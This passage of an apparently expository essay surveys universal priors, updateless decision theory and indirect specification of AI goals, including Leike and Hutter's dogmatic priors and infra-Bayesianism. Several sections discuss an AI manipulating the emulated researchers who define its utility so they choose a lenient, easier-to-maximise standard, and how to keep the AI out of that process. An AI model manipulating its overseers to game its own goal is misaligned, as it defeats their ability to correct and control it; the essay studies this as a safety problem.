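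The reader who replied agreed in principle, but thought the AI needs some operating principles from the start. These principles have to permit fundamental correction as the research inside the emulation proceeds, and be good enough at the outset for that correction to happen.

The second requirement is hard to meet because the emulated human exists only in a definition. The AI can't ask the human questions, so it has to predict the answers, which requires starting beliefs about how people reason. An AI with the uniform prior over observations could never learn how people reason or find out that its prior was bad.

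The first requirement seems to conflict with Dai's point that an agent with a built-in prior expects to gain nothing by replacing it, unless the weights on worlds are part of U. An AI that moves its weights from (0.66, 0.34) to (0.9, 0.1) after working out what the community would decide has then learned more about its goal and, by its own standards, hasn't replaced anything. But this helps only with the weights the community sets, and the beliefs the AI uses to predict the community stay as its designers made them.

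The AI might also try to influence the answer. If the emulated researchers simulate it while deciding on the weights, it has an incentive to behave in ways that lead them to favour worlds where high scores are easy to get. One reader considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity. The reply was that the researchers shouldn't run the AI in the early stages, just as they shouldn't run any other dangerous program, but could include it later, once they knew how to do so safely.

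### Putting the universal prior into the goal

Designers could avoid the question of what the AI should assume by writing the universal prior into its goal. Vladimir Slepnev proposed this in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), crediting ideas from Christiano and Gary Drescher. He wanted to solve a practical problem. Dai's original formulation requires the agent to recognise humans, or even paperclips, in the run of an arbitrary physics program, and nobody knows how to do that.

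Slepnev's agent instead tries to make a chosen string of bits more probable under the universal prior. It can do this even though the prior is a mathematical object, because the prior's definition covers all programs, including any that generate a world containing the agent, and the agent's actions help determine what those programs output. Suppose a world takes 400 bits to generate, and another 50 bits are enough to pick out one place in it and read the data there. If the agent makes the chosen string appear at that place, it adds 2^(-450) to the string's probability. Making the string appear at another place that also takes 50 bits to pick out adds the same amount again.

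If the string describes the shape of a paperclip, the agent has a reason to cover the Earth with things that look like paperclips from as many points of view as possible. Slepnev thought it would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, though less likely to destroy itself by mining its own processor for silicon. He feared well-meaning people would choose strings that describe happy brains. He thought this could work and might be better than some other AI outcomes, but would still sacrifice many human values.

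Some goals of this kind don't fit the usual form, which gives each world a weight and a utility. Slepnev's example is minimizing |P(A) − P(B)|, where P(A) is the probability of a paperclip string and P(B) is the probability of a staple string. Two equally weighted worlds, one full of paperclips and the other full of staples, could balance perfectly even though neither is balanced on its own. A utility function can't replace the universal prior here, because the goal refers to the prior as a whole.

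One reader objected that a physical description of a computer's memory looks nothing like the string stored in it. Another said a short program could translate one into the other. A third doubted this and expected that finding and interpreting the memory would often take more data than specifying both the universe and the stored string. If so, the agent might get better results from obscure ways of decoding matter than from anything its designers would recognise as a paperclip.

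### Utilities for every mathematical world

The AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy gave a more systematic construction in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). She represents a universe as an infinite sequence x of zeros and ones and weights these sequences by the Solomonoff measure, a form of the universal prior. The agent maximises the average utility U(x) under these weights. Kosoy assumes that U is bounded, meaning its values stay between fixed limits, so that the average exists.

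Kosoy's example uses the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. An agent inside the grid wants as many gliders as possible but cares less about later ones. To remove the agent's assumption that the Game of Life is all there is, Kosoy fixes a translation f between binary sequences and grid histories, including histories that break the rules. The new utility function counts gliders among the cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

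This agent would care about a Game of Life running on a computer in our universe. A short program that generates our universe, combined with another that extracts the cells from the computer's memory, is a fairly short program for that grid, so the grid gets substantial weight. Kosoy suggests building a utility function for human values in the same way, with people's innate picture of the world in place of the grid. An agent that maximised it would care about anything a short program could translate into that picture, such as biological humans and emulated brains.

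The translation f is a matter of choice, and changing it can alter the weights by a factor of up to about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the change. Kosoy compares this to the choice of reference machine. One reader replied that such a factor is harmless in Solomonoff induction, where it causes at most about K errors, but that an agent can't collect evidence about its utilities in the same way. This criticism is sound, and it also applies to the reference machine once the weights are part of the goal.

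The construction also changes how the agent values the future. A program can run a universe for T steps, discard that output and start its sequence from there, so a late moment in one sequence is the first moment in another. Describing T takes very few bits if T is a number such as 10^100, but more than 300 bits for a typical number of that size. The agent therefore cares far more about some very distant times than its original discounting suggests, and far more than it cares about other times close to them. Dai saw no reason to care especially about moments with short descriptions. He thought the universal prior might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of reality, not determine how much it should. He also wanted to allow for uncomputable worlds, and would have needed much stronger arguments before building Kosoy's measure into a powerful AI.

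When Dai asked how we could know which universal machine underlies reality, Kosoy replied that we can treat only the product of utility and measure as meaningful. Changing the machine is then a way of changing the utility function. If every bounded utility function is allowed, the universal prior only determines how quickly these products must shrink as worlds get more complicated.

### Why the utilities have to be bounded

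De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that agents of this kind can't have unbounded utilities. His agent exchanges actions and perceptions with an environment in separate steps, and three assumptions do most of the work:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment. There is also a computable rule that assigns each program a positive number no larger than the probability of the environment that it describes. The weights 2^(-n) satisfy this.
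2. Utility depends on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc considers this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families.
3. The utility function is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can find, for any number m, some finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m whatever comes afterwards.

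Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, whatever the agent has observed. If utility is unbounded below in the same sense, expected utility is minus infinity or undefined.

The proof shows that utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. For any length limit, there is a largest number that a program within the limit prints before it stops. Like the busy beaver numbers in Dai's betting game, this maximum grows faster than every computable function. We can use the program that prints it to build an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers at least that much utility. The environment's program is only slightly longer than the original one, so its probability shrinks at a computable rate. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such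 terms can't converge to a finite value.

These environments ignore what the agent does, so they cancel out when it compares two policies. But a few extra bits turn each of them into an environment that delivers the enormous utility only if the agent takes a particular action next, and other variants do the same for a different action. The difference between the two policies then contains infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones, so the comparison fails too.

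De Blanc's theorem concerns an agent that is outside its environment and updates. Kosoy gives the same reason for requiring bounded utilities in an updateless setting, where utilities may grow as fast as those maximum numbers while the weights fall only as 2^(-K). A reader doubted that human values are bounded, since someone might live forever. Kosoy answered that a bounded utility function can still assign extra value to living forever. For example, T years of life could be worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, and eternal life could be worth 2.

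In Christiano's proposal, U is the output of people with an unlimited computer, who could output any number they can define. If the AI's credences in the possible outputs fall no faster than universal weights, its expected U may not exist. Even a single extreme hypothesis can dominate the expectation. Suppose that in the earlier example U were a thousand times larger whenever it favours complicated worlds. Committing to the complicated world would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90,000, or about 27,000, against about 3,060 for the simple one, although the AI still thinks it more likely that U favours simple worlds. Designers can prevent both problems by replacing any output below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. The expected value of U then lies between 0 and 1, however complicated U is.

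De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to an agent with unbounded utilities if its weights fall fast enough to eventually drop below every computable positive bound. For example, they could fall as 2^(-n)/B(n), where B(n) is the largest number that an n-bit program prints. But if the utilities grow no faster than B(n), moving the factor 1/B(n) from the weights to the utilities gives an agent with universal weights and bounded utilities that makes all the same choices.

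## Which universal prior, and can it describe a world that contains the agent?

Bounding the utilities makes the agent's sums converge, but every weight in them still depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. A program written for one machine can run on another with a translator in front of it, so if the translator takes 200 bits, no program gets more than 200 bits longer and no weight falls by a factor of more than 2^200. Such a factor is tolerable for a predictor, because it reduces the total logarithmic score by at most 200 bits, even over an infinite future.

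Nobody has a comparable theorem for agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can't be one for AIXI, because with some reference machines AIXI behaves badly throughout its lifetime.

### A prior that punishes exploration

One of their constructions makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that a designer picks, such as doing nothing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does a policy's value, which is a discounted average of its future rewards. The designer also picks a small threshold ε.

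1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ of environments. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Since π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers.
2. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is still universal.
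3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. No observation can favour one over the other, so the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
4. A departure from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever the agent expects more than ε from π, it follows π.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent can pull one of two levers. The first gives a reward of 0.02 per pull, the second gives 1, and π always pulls the first. AIXI is 99 per cent sure that pulling the second lever leads to hell, so it values pulling it at 0.0099 at most. It therefore pulls the first lever forever and never learns what reward the second gives.

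The change of prior would have little effect on a predictor. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so the predictor's total logarithmic score would worsen by fewer than 8 bits. But a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it need not learn anything about the rewards a different policy would have received.

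AIXI earns the highest average reward when environments are weighted by its own prior, but Leike and Hutter showed that this means little without a fixed reference machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the maximum. Another defense of AIXI, that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, applies equally to every policy, because for each one there are environments that reward its particular choices and punish all others.

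In a second construction, the reference machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions, flipping each action whose corresponding bit is 1. Every scrambling has equal weight, so these actions make no difference to what the agent expects. If it cares only about its first m steps, all policies are equally good. This machine looks contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits.

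One response is to rule out unnatural machines. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt, which looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another approach is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. This leaves the choice of standard open and might not exclude dogmatic machines. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs with a 7-bit translator. The translator in the other direction is also short if the standard machine and π both have short descriptions.

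The construction has limits. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by later punishment, and AIXI with this horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. Bayesian agents with a long enough horizon also do well in a class of environments where they can always recover from mistakes. More generally, designers can add a drive to explore. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible value on average over time, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, since even the best policy earns almost nothing there.

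### What an updateless agent inherits

We can turn ν into a world program that contains the agent and punishes it for departing from π. With the same two levers, the world program has weight 0.5 and the ordinary worlds together have weight 0.005. Always pulling the first lever scores

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0101,

and switching to the second scores at most 0.005. A UDT agent therefore inherits the dogma unchanged. It also has no reason to adopt a drive to explore, because any policy that tries the second lever scores worse by its starting weights. Designers would have to impose exploration on it.

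A UDT agent can be worse off than AIXI, because it can keep guarding against a world that its evidence has ruled out. Suppose someone forces AIXI to pull the second lever once, and no punishment follows. This refutes ν, so AIXI can then pull either lever. A UDT agent could too, since ν never produces that history and the agent's reward in ν doesn't depend on what it does there. But suppose we replace ν with a world that inspects the agent's whole policy and punishes any departure from π, even after histories that this world never produces. A policy of switching levers after an unpunished accident loses 0.01 in that world and gains less than 0.005 elsewhere. The UDT agent therefore goes back to the first lever, even though the lack of punishment proved that it isn't in that world.

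A designer doesn't have to choose such a machine, and an ordinary programming language probably has no one-bit program for hell. The invariance theorem still doesn't justify treating the choice as unimportant, because the choice stops mattering only once data outweighs a constant factor. For an updateless agent, that happens only in the limited way described in Section 4.

### Approximations that never agree

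The universal prior's predictions are uncomputable, so a working agent has to approximate them. Defenders usually respond to complaints about the reference machine by saying that universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and to complaints about computability by saying that a computer can approximate any of these priors.

These answers are hard to combine. The convergence result depends on every universal prior giving positive probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument from Section 3, a computable approximation must give probability zero to some computable sequence. Let p be one such approximation and D the sequence that Putnam's argument constructs for it. A different approximation p′ may miss a different sequence and give D probability one quarter. If the data then follow D, p′ soon gives each correct next bit a probability close to one,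 but p never gives it a probability above one half. Although both are updated on the same data, the difference between their probabilities that the sequence will follow D forever approaches one, the largest possible difference.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. That would restore convergence, but these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and the prior was supposed to rule out none. Alternatively, the defender could claim that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that approximations only help to report it. But it is unclear what could make this true of a physical machine whose behaviour follows entirely from a computable rule.

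The difficulty for UDT is that an agent can't calculate what a world program does, including whether the program ever runs a copy of the agent. The agent can easily calculate the program's weight, 2^(-n), by counting its bits. Two UDT agents could share a reference machine, agree on every weight, and still rank policies differently because they make different guesses about what long computations do. The convergence answer doesn't help with this disagreement, because it applies to predictors that condition on shared data.

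### Worlds that no computer can generate

A universal prior over ordinary programs gives no weight to a world containing a genuine halting box, the device from Section 3 that reports whether each program ever stops. Dai has proposed using oracle machines, computers with a black box that answers some question no ordinary computer can. If the reference machine has a halting oracle, a short program can generate a world with a halting box.

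The change would affect what an updateless agent does. Under the ordinary prior, the agent can act only for worlds that imitate the box for a while, and an imitation that is right about the first million programs needs roughly 20 extra bits to store how many of them halt. With the oracle, a world containing a genuine box doesn't need those bits, so it gets about a million times as much weight as that imitation. The agent can then adopt a policy of relying on the box if it passes every test the agent can run.

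But a halting oracle for ordinary programs can't determine which programs that use the oracle will halt, so a world containing a box that solves this harder problem again gets no weight. A stronger oracle would include that world but leave out the next one, and so on without end. Dai's argument from Section 3, that no definable prior is truly universal, applies at every stage. Oracle machines extend the range of worlds the agent can care about, but they make the prior even harder to approximate, and someone still has to choose how strong an oracle to use.

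### One distribution for actions and percepts

Uncomputability also causes a problem for Dai's formula for UDT, which assumes that some world program runs the agent's code S. If the ideal agent's S had to sum exactly over all world programs, it wouldn't be a program, so no world in the sum could run it. AIXI has the same problem, but it matters less because AIXI's environments never include AIXI.

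The most direct fix is to apply the universal distribution to the entire history of actions and percepts, so that the same hypotheses must explain both. People had long assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter examined it rigorously in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, predicts the next percept by conditioning on the whole history, including its own actions, so a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned those actions high probability.

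They tested it on about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. AIXI's mixture handles this easily because it includes the copying environment, which predicts every reward correctly. For joint AIXI, they proved that some sequence of actions drives the probability of perfect copying to zero. The proof uses a theorem about strings in which every second bit repeats the one before it. If the other bits come from a suitably chosen uncomputable sequence, the probability that the universal distribution assigns to the repetition does not converge to one.

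Solomonoff's rescaling, described in Section 1, removes the failure. The rescaled version eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, though the question is open. Their negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the sequence that makes its predictions fail, so nobody knows whether it behaves well in practice.

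### Universes that contain their own predictors

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the missing agent by having the agent use a weighted mixture of universes, where a universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such a mixture converges to correct predictions if it gives the true universe positive weight, a condition known as having a grain of truth.

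The condition is hard to meet when the true universe contains other agents that use such mixtures. Suppose two agents each consider a list of policies that the other might follow. Agent 1 works out its best policy, which may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it to that list changes agent 2's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. Adding that policy to agent 1's list changes agent 1's policy, and so on.

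Meulemans and colleagues escape the regress by finding a fixed point. They give every program access to the same oracle, which answers questions of the form "after history h, does ρ give the next bit b a probability above p?", where ρ is the universal mixture of all these programs. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

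An example from an earlier type of oracle shows why it needs this freedom. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction.

They proved that a suitable oracle exists for every universal prior of the usual kind. An agent that uses ρ to make its decisions is then a program with access to the oracle, so the mixture includes universes that contain one or more such agents. Each agent's predictions converge to the truth about its surroundings, itself and the other agents, including what they predict about it.

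Each program has to fix the maximum number of questions to the oracle before it produces its next bit, so an agent can only approximate the value of its options over a finite number of steps, though it can look further ahead as time goes on. All agents also have to share a prior. Reflective oracles, an earlier type that Christiano introduced with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor in 2015, allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they assign arbitrary outputs to programs that would otherwise run forever without printing anything. Wyeth and Hutter like reflective oracles because an algorithm can approach one in the limit, but they point out that agents using them still have unbounded computing power.

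These embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The universal prior supports this reasoning. If a policy and an environment each take 1,000 bits to describe but share a 900-bit routine, a program for both needs about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000. The combination therefore gets about 2^900 times the weight it would have if the prior treated the two as independent. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for every reference machine, the prior contains universes in which agent and environment are linked as strongly as one likes.

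This comes close to Dai's picture, in which an agent's choice also determines what its copies do. But the agents still update even though they are placed inside their world, so they refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger.

It also does not remove the dependence on the reference machine. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, the paper uses Leike and Hutter's method to construct a machine and a computable environment in which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its mixture contains the true universe. A further result is that, for any environment and any collection of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make every policy in the collection look optimal and that the agents' observations will never contradict. A grain of truth ensures correct predictions about what will happen, but not about what would have happened if the agent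 had acted differently.

### Actions as interventions

An agent that learns from its own actions can also become more confident in a program without learning anything about the world. Suppose two programs make identical predictions about how the world responds to any action, but one takes action A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent gives them equal weight, chooses an action at random from the mixture, and happens to take A. If the agent updates on that action, the first program's weight rises to 0.9 and the chance of taking A next time rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

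*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) avoids this by treating actions as interventions. As in the work on embedded universes, each hypothesis is a program that generates both actions and observations. But the agent updates a program's weight only by multiplying it by the probability the program gave to the observation, given the action taken. In the example, the two programs keep equal weights.

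Ortega's agent picks a program at random in proportion to the current weights and does what that program would do next. It has no reward to maximise, and its behaviour is judged against what the world would have written in its place. In a stream of questions and answers, for example, a coin toss decides whether the world supplies each answer, which the agent then learns from, or the agent has to supply it. The agent can't tell beforehand which will happen, so it uses the same rule to predict an answer as to produce one.

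Let w be the starting weight of the program that matches the real world. Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's answers and the world's is at most

r · ln(1/w),

where r is the largest value that the odds of the agent having to answer can take. With a fair coin r is 1, and with a weight of 2^(-1000) the limit is about 693. If each question has exactly one right answer, the agent is expected to give fewer than about 693 wrong ones over an infinite sequence. If the agent has to answer nine times out of ten, the limit is about 6,240. So an agent can get from the universal prior a guarantee about its actions of the same kind that Solomonoff proved for predictions.

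Many real situations would violate the guarantee's conditions. It can fail if the choice of who answers depends on the hidden answer, or if the agent can detect that its turn is coming. Ortega also assumes an idealised ability to sample from uncomputable distributions, and says that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. For example, an agent that faithfully continues a harmful pattern would still meet the guarantee.

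Ortega's rule helps with embedding, but it has a drawback that matters for UDT. As in causal decision theory, the agent learns nothing from its own choice, not even what an exact copy is about to do. A UDT agent needs neither Ortega's rule nor the opposite one, because it doesn't condition on its actions. It therefore can't reinforce its own habits, and it accounts for its copies by working out how each world program would run under each policy. This avoids both problems in principle, but it depends on a black box that Dai called mathematical intuition, which nobody has built.

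### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

All these repairs are meant to include the true world among the agent's hypotheses, in some cases with the help of an oracle. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, starts from the assumption that this will usually fail. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so the exact truth is probably too complicated to be one of its hypotheses.

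An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis could be "every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits could be anything". The string on which the universal distribution fails in Wyeth and Hutter's proof fits this hypothesis, because the hypothesis leaves the uncomputable bits open.

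To evaluate a policy under such a hypothesis, the agent calculates the policy's expected utility for every distribution in the set and takes the lowest value. It then looks for the policy with the highest minimum. Suppose it can bet on any bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It bets on the repeated bits, because those bets always win, and declines the rest, because a fixed guess about any other bit could lose every time.

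If one of the sets contains the true world, and the agent can learn which one without fatal experiments, the theory therefore guarantees only that the agent's performance will eventually be close to the best achievable worst case for that set, or better. A Bayesian agent that knew the exact distribution could do better. But the infra-Bayesian guarantee holds even if none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely, a case that Solomonoff's theorem does not cover.

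Updating is also unusual in this theory, because when an observation rules out part of a hypothesis, the agent keeps a record of the utility expected in that part. We can model the counterfactual mugging as a set of two worlds, one in which Omega predicts payment and one in which it predicts refusal. As a technical device, we give the agent infinite utility if it proves the prediction wrong, so a world with a wrong prediction is never the worst case. After seeing tails, the agent still has 5,000 on record from the heads branch of the first world and 0 from that of the second. The tails branch has probability one half, so paying costs 50 in expectation. The worst case is therefore 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. The agent pays, as a UDT agent would, even though it has updated.

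Kosoy's 2021 physicalist version removes the boundary between agent and environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets it aside, along with UDT, as a more extreme departure from AIXI. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computations, including the agent's own program. The bridge transform uses this belief to determine which computations the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a computation if its physical state would have been different had the computation's output been different. For example, a calculator displaying 8,633 runs the multiplication of 89 by 97 because its display would have changed if the product were different, whereas digits scratched into a stone by chance would have stayed the same.

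The agent's preferences depend on which computations the world runs and what they output. The agent has no privileged input channel, and has to work out where in the world, if anywhere, its own program is running. This makes precise what it means for a world program to "contain" the agent, which Dai's 2009 design takes for granted. But the 2021 version requires that running an additional computation never make the world worse by the agent's standards, so the agent can't regard a world with suffering in it as worse than an empty one. Many people would reject that as an account of their values.

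A simplicity prior remains in both versions. The agent has many hypotheses, and it needs weights to combine them. If hypothesis H_i takes n_i bits to describe, a natural score for a policy is

Σ 2^(-n_i) · (the policy's lowest expected utility in H_i).

The description lengths again depend on a reference machine. The weights mostly affect how long the agent takes to learn which hypothesis applies if it can learn this safely, but they can determine what it does for the rest of its life if a single wrong action could be fatal. A set may contain just one distribution, so a designer could give 99 per cent of the total weight to Leike and Hutter's environment ν. The infra-Bayesian agent would then keep pulling the lever that gives a reward of 0.02.

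## Could the agent work out where its own utility function came from?

Christiano thought it likely that an AI which treats its environment as a draw from a universal distribution could reason about where its utility function came from. He didn't spell out the reasoning, but for the goal he proposed one can reconstruct it in five steps:

1. The agent reads its own source code, which includes the definition of U. There it finds an enormous file of data, a search for a model that explains the data, and an idealised computer for the model to use.
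2. It considers the world programs that run this code. The ones with the most weight have similar histories, in which simple physical laws produce a planet, life evolves, and people scan a brain and write an AI.
3. It observes the people around it and learns how they think, argue and change their minds.
4. It compares the data in its goal with what it knows about these people's brains. The two match, so it concludes that the model in the definition behaves roughly as one of these people would.
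5. It predicts what such a person would do with unlimited time and computing power, and so what number they would output.

### How a look at the world can teach mathematics

Nothing the agent sees can change U, which has the same value in every world. Observation can still change what the agent believes about U, because the agent doesn't know everything that follows from the definition. In the hash version of the proposal from Section 2, the agent can't recover the brain data from the definition, but it might find the original file on a hard drive in the next room. It can then calculate the file's hash, see that it matches the one in the definition, and use the file in its reasoning about U. It has solved a mathematical problem by searching a building. (A short hash fits many files, so the definition also has to specify which one counts, for instance the simplest.)

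In the ordinary version the agent already has the data and lacks an understanding of how the model would behave. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the model behaves like the people it sees, and that these people would, with 90 per cent probability, want a certain forest preserved. If the model behaves in some other way, the agent has no idea what it would want and puts the chance at 50 per cent. Its credence that U favours preserving the forest is then

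0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88.

If the agent were only 10 per cent sure that the model resembles these people, the result would be 0.54, and it would learn almost nothing about its goal from years of studying them.

The argument therefore depends on the link in step 4. There is a good case for that link in the version of the proposal that searches for the program most likely to have produced the data under the universal prior. Both the search and the agent's weights on worlds favour short programs, so if the shortest account of how the data got into the agent's code involves a human brain, the search will probably find something that works like a human brain too. But this is a claim about the output of a computation that nobody can run, and universal weights on worlds don't determine how much confidence it deserves. The agent has to judge that using what Dai called its mathematical intuition.

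### A billion bits of brain

Step 2 rests on a comparison of program lengths. Suppose the recording in U's definition is a billion bits long. One world program contains the whole recording written out literally and generates a computer that runs the agent. Another generates physics, life and people, and the recording comes from a scan of one of those people. The second program must specify everything about the recording that physics and biology leave open, such as the person's genes and memories and the noise in the scanner. If it needs 600 million bits in all, including the laws of physics, it is 400 million bits shorter than the first and has 2^(400,000,000) times the weight.

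The figure of 400 million is invented, but the argument depends on there being some such saving. If 99 per cent of the recording were scanner noise, knowledge of brains could save at most 10 million bits. There are also better alternatives than the literal program, such as one that compresses the recording with a statistical model of brain scans and never generates a person. If this saved 350 million bits, the program for the world with people would be only 50 million bits shorter. That would still be an overwhelming advantage, and a program that eliminated it would probably have to contain something that worked very much like a brain.

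The example also assumes that each program generates a single history. A program of a few hundred bits could instead generate every possible history. The agent's code would then appear in some histories with people and some without, and the program would need no extra bits to produce it. We would then have to compare histories within that one program. If coin tosses decide how each history goes, histories in which people make the recording are more common, by roughly the same factor, than histories in which a billion tosses happen to produce it. Whether an updateless agent should care how common a history is depends on its utility function.

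The choice of reference machine matters less here than it did for Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent. A 1,000-bit translator between machines could reduce the lead from 400,000,000 bits to 399,999,000. Only a machine with something like the recording already built in could reverse the result.

### The same inference without updating

An updating agent would observe its own code and rule out the worlds that don't contain it. A UDT agent reaches the same decision by comparing policies, without ruling out any worlds.

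Suppose the agent can either study the people around it before acting or act at once on its own best guess. In the world with people, studying them raises its score from 50 to 88. In the world with the literal recording, there is nobody to study, and the wasted effort lowers its score from 50 to 49. Worlds that never run the agent's code and don't otherwise depend on its output add the same amount to both policies, so they don't affect the comparison. Studying the people is therefore better unless the literal world has more than 38 times the weight of the world with people.

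When an updateless agent "infers" that people wrote its goal, it adopts a policy that makes sense in worlds where people did. The difference from ordinary inference matters when something in another world predicts what the code would do, because the agent still counts that world when it compares policies, even though the code never runs there. It also still counts worlds in which a simulator staged the people and the scan.

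The threshold of 38 also indicates that the inference needs little from the prior. The universal prior favours the world with people by a factor with 120 million digits, but a factor of one would have been enough. A designer could instead list a thousand models of how files come to be on computers, including "somebody recorded something and saved it", and give each the same weight.

An agent with the uniform prior from Section 3 can't get even this far. If it compares the recording with the scanned person's brain and the first 500 million bits all match, it still puts the chance that the next bit will match at one half. The agent needs some inductive prior for this step, but one as narrow as Laplace's would be enough.

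### Goals too short to have a history

Unlike a long recording, a goal such as "the number of primes below a million" carries hardly any evidence of where it came from. Its definition takes perhaps a hundred bits, so including it in a world without explaining its origin adds at most that many bits to the world's description. People, aliens or a random process could have produced it, and the definition gives the agent almost no reason to favor one origin over another. This does no harm as long as the agent can calculate the answer (78,498) itself.

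The difficult case is a goal that is short and impossible to compute, as in the hash version. If the hash is 256 bits long, including it adds 256 bits to the description of a world without people. It adds just as many to the description of a world with people, because knowledge of brains doesn't help to predict a hash. The world with people therefore loses its advantage of 400 million bits, even though the definition still refers to the same brain.

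The agent may have other evidence, such as the rest of its code, which could run to millions of bits and include English comments and the habits of a particular programming team. It also has its observations. A policy's response to "I see people, and a file whose hash matches" affects its score only in worlds that produce that observation or depend on that response, and few of the simple ones lack people. So an agent whose utility function has a short definition can still find its authors if it can observe its environment and they left traces there, but it can't do so from the definition alone.

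### What if the agent uses this knowledge on its authors?

An agent that can predict the emulated people can also ask how their decisions depend on it. In the replies to Christiano's comment, one reader feared that the AI would use this dependence to make the emulated human output a definition that is easy to maximise. Suppose the community will choose between a demanding standard, by which the AI expects to score 0.6, and a lenient one, by which it expects 0.99. Suppose also that the choice depends partly on how the community thinks the AI will behave. If the AI can raise the chance of the lenient standard from 10 to 30 per cent, its expected score rises by 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.08. The AI does this through the behaviour the community predicts, without sending a message or changing any memory.

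Another participant replied that the AI controls the emulated people only if they listen to it. He called this the reverse of keeping an AI in a box, because the people inside the program have to keep the AI out. The program should take no input and output its result blindly.

The reply is right about the early stages, but the community can't exclude the AI for good. If nothing in the process that defines U ever depends on what the AI does, U has the same value under every policy and the AI has no reason to prefer any action. Christiano answered that the researchers let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. The participant who wanted to keep the AI out then narrowed the restriction, so that the AI may influence the final number but not the people who prepare its definition. The community could first settle on a standard without considering the AI, then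 look at what the AI does and score it by that standard.

The reader who had raised the objection understood Christiano to be treating this line as a safety rule that might not last. The researchers might decide to relax it, for example by partly simulating the AI to see how it would respond to each possible standard. They might also let the AI in by accident. The universal prior is an obvious tool for making predictions with an unlimited computer, and some of the programs it covers simulate worlds that contain the AI. A process with no input channel can still depend on the AI in this way. The emulated researchers therefore have to keep the AI out of the first stage themselves, because nothing in the definition of U does so. Making the AI less capable wouldn't help, because it needs the same reasoning to understand its goal as it would use to exploit the researchers.

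### From what people do to what they want

Christiano's agent has to predict what a person would output. Many other proposals require an AI to work out what people want, which is harder, because a person's behaviour depends on both their aims and how well they pursue them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations can't separate the two.

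They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the AI already knows the person's whole policy π, which is the most it could learn from observation. It must then find the right pair among those with p(R) = π.

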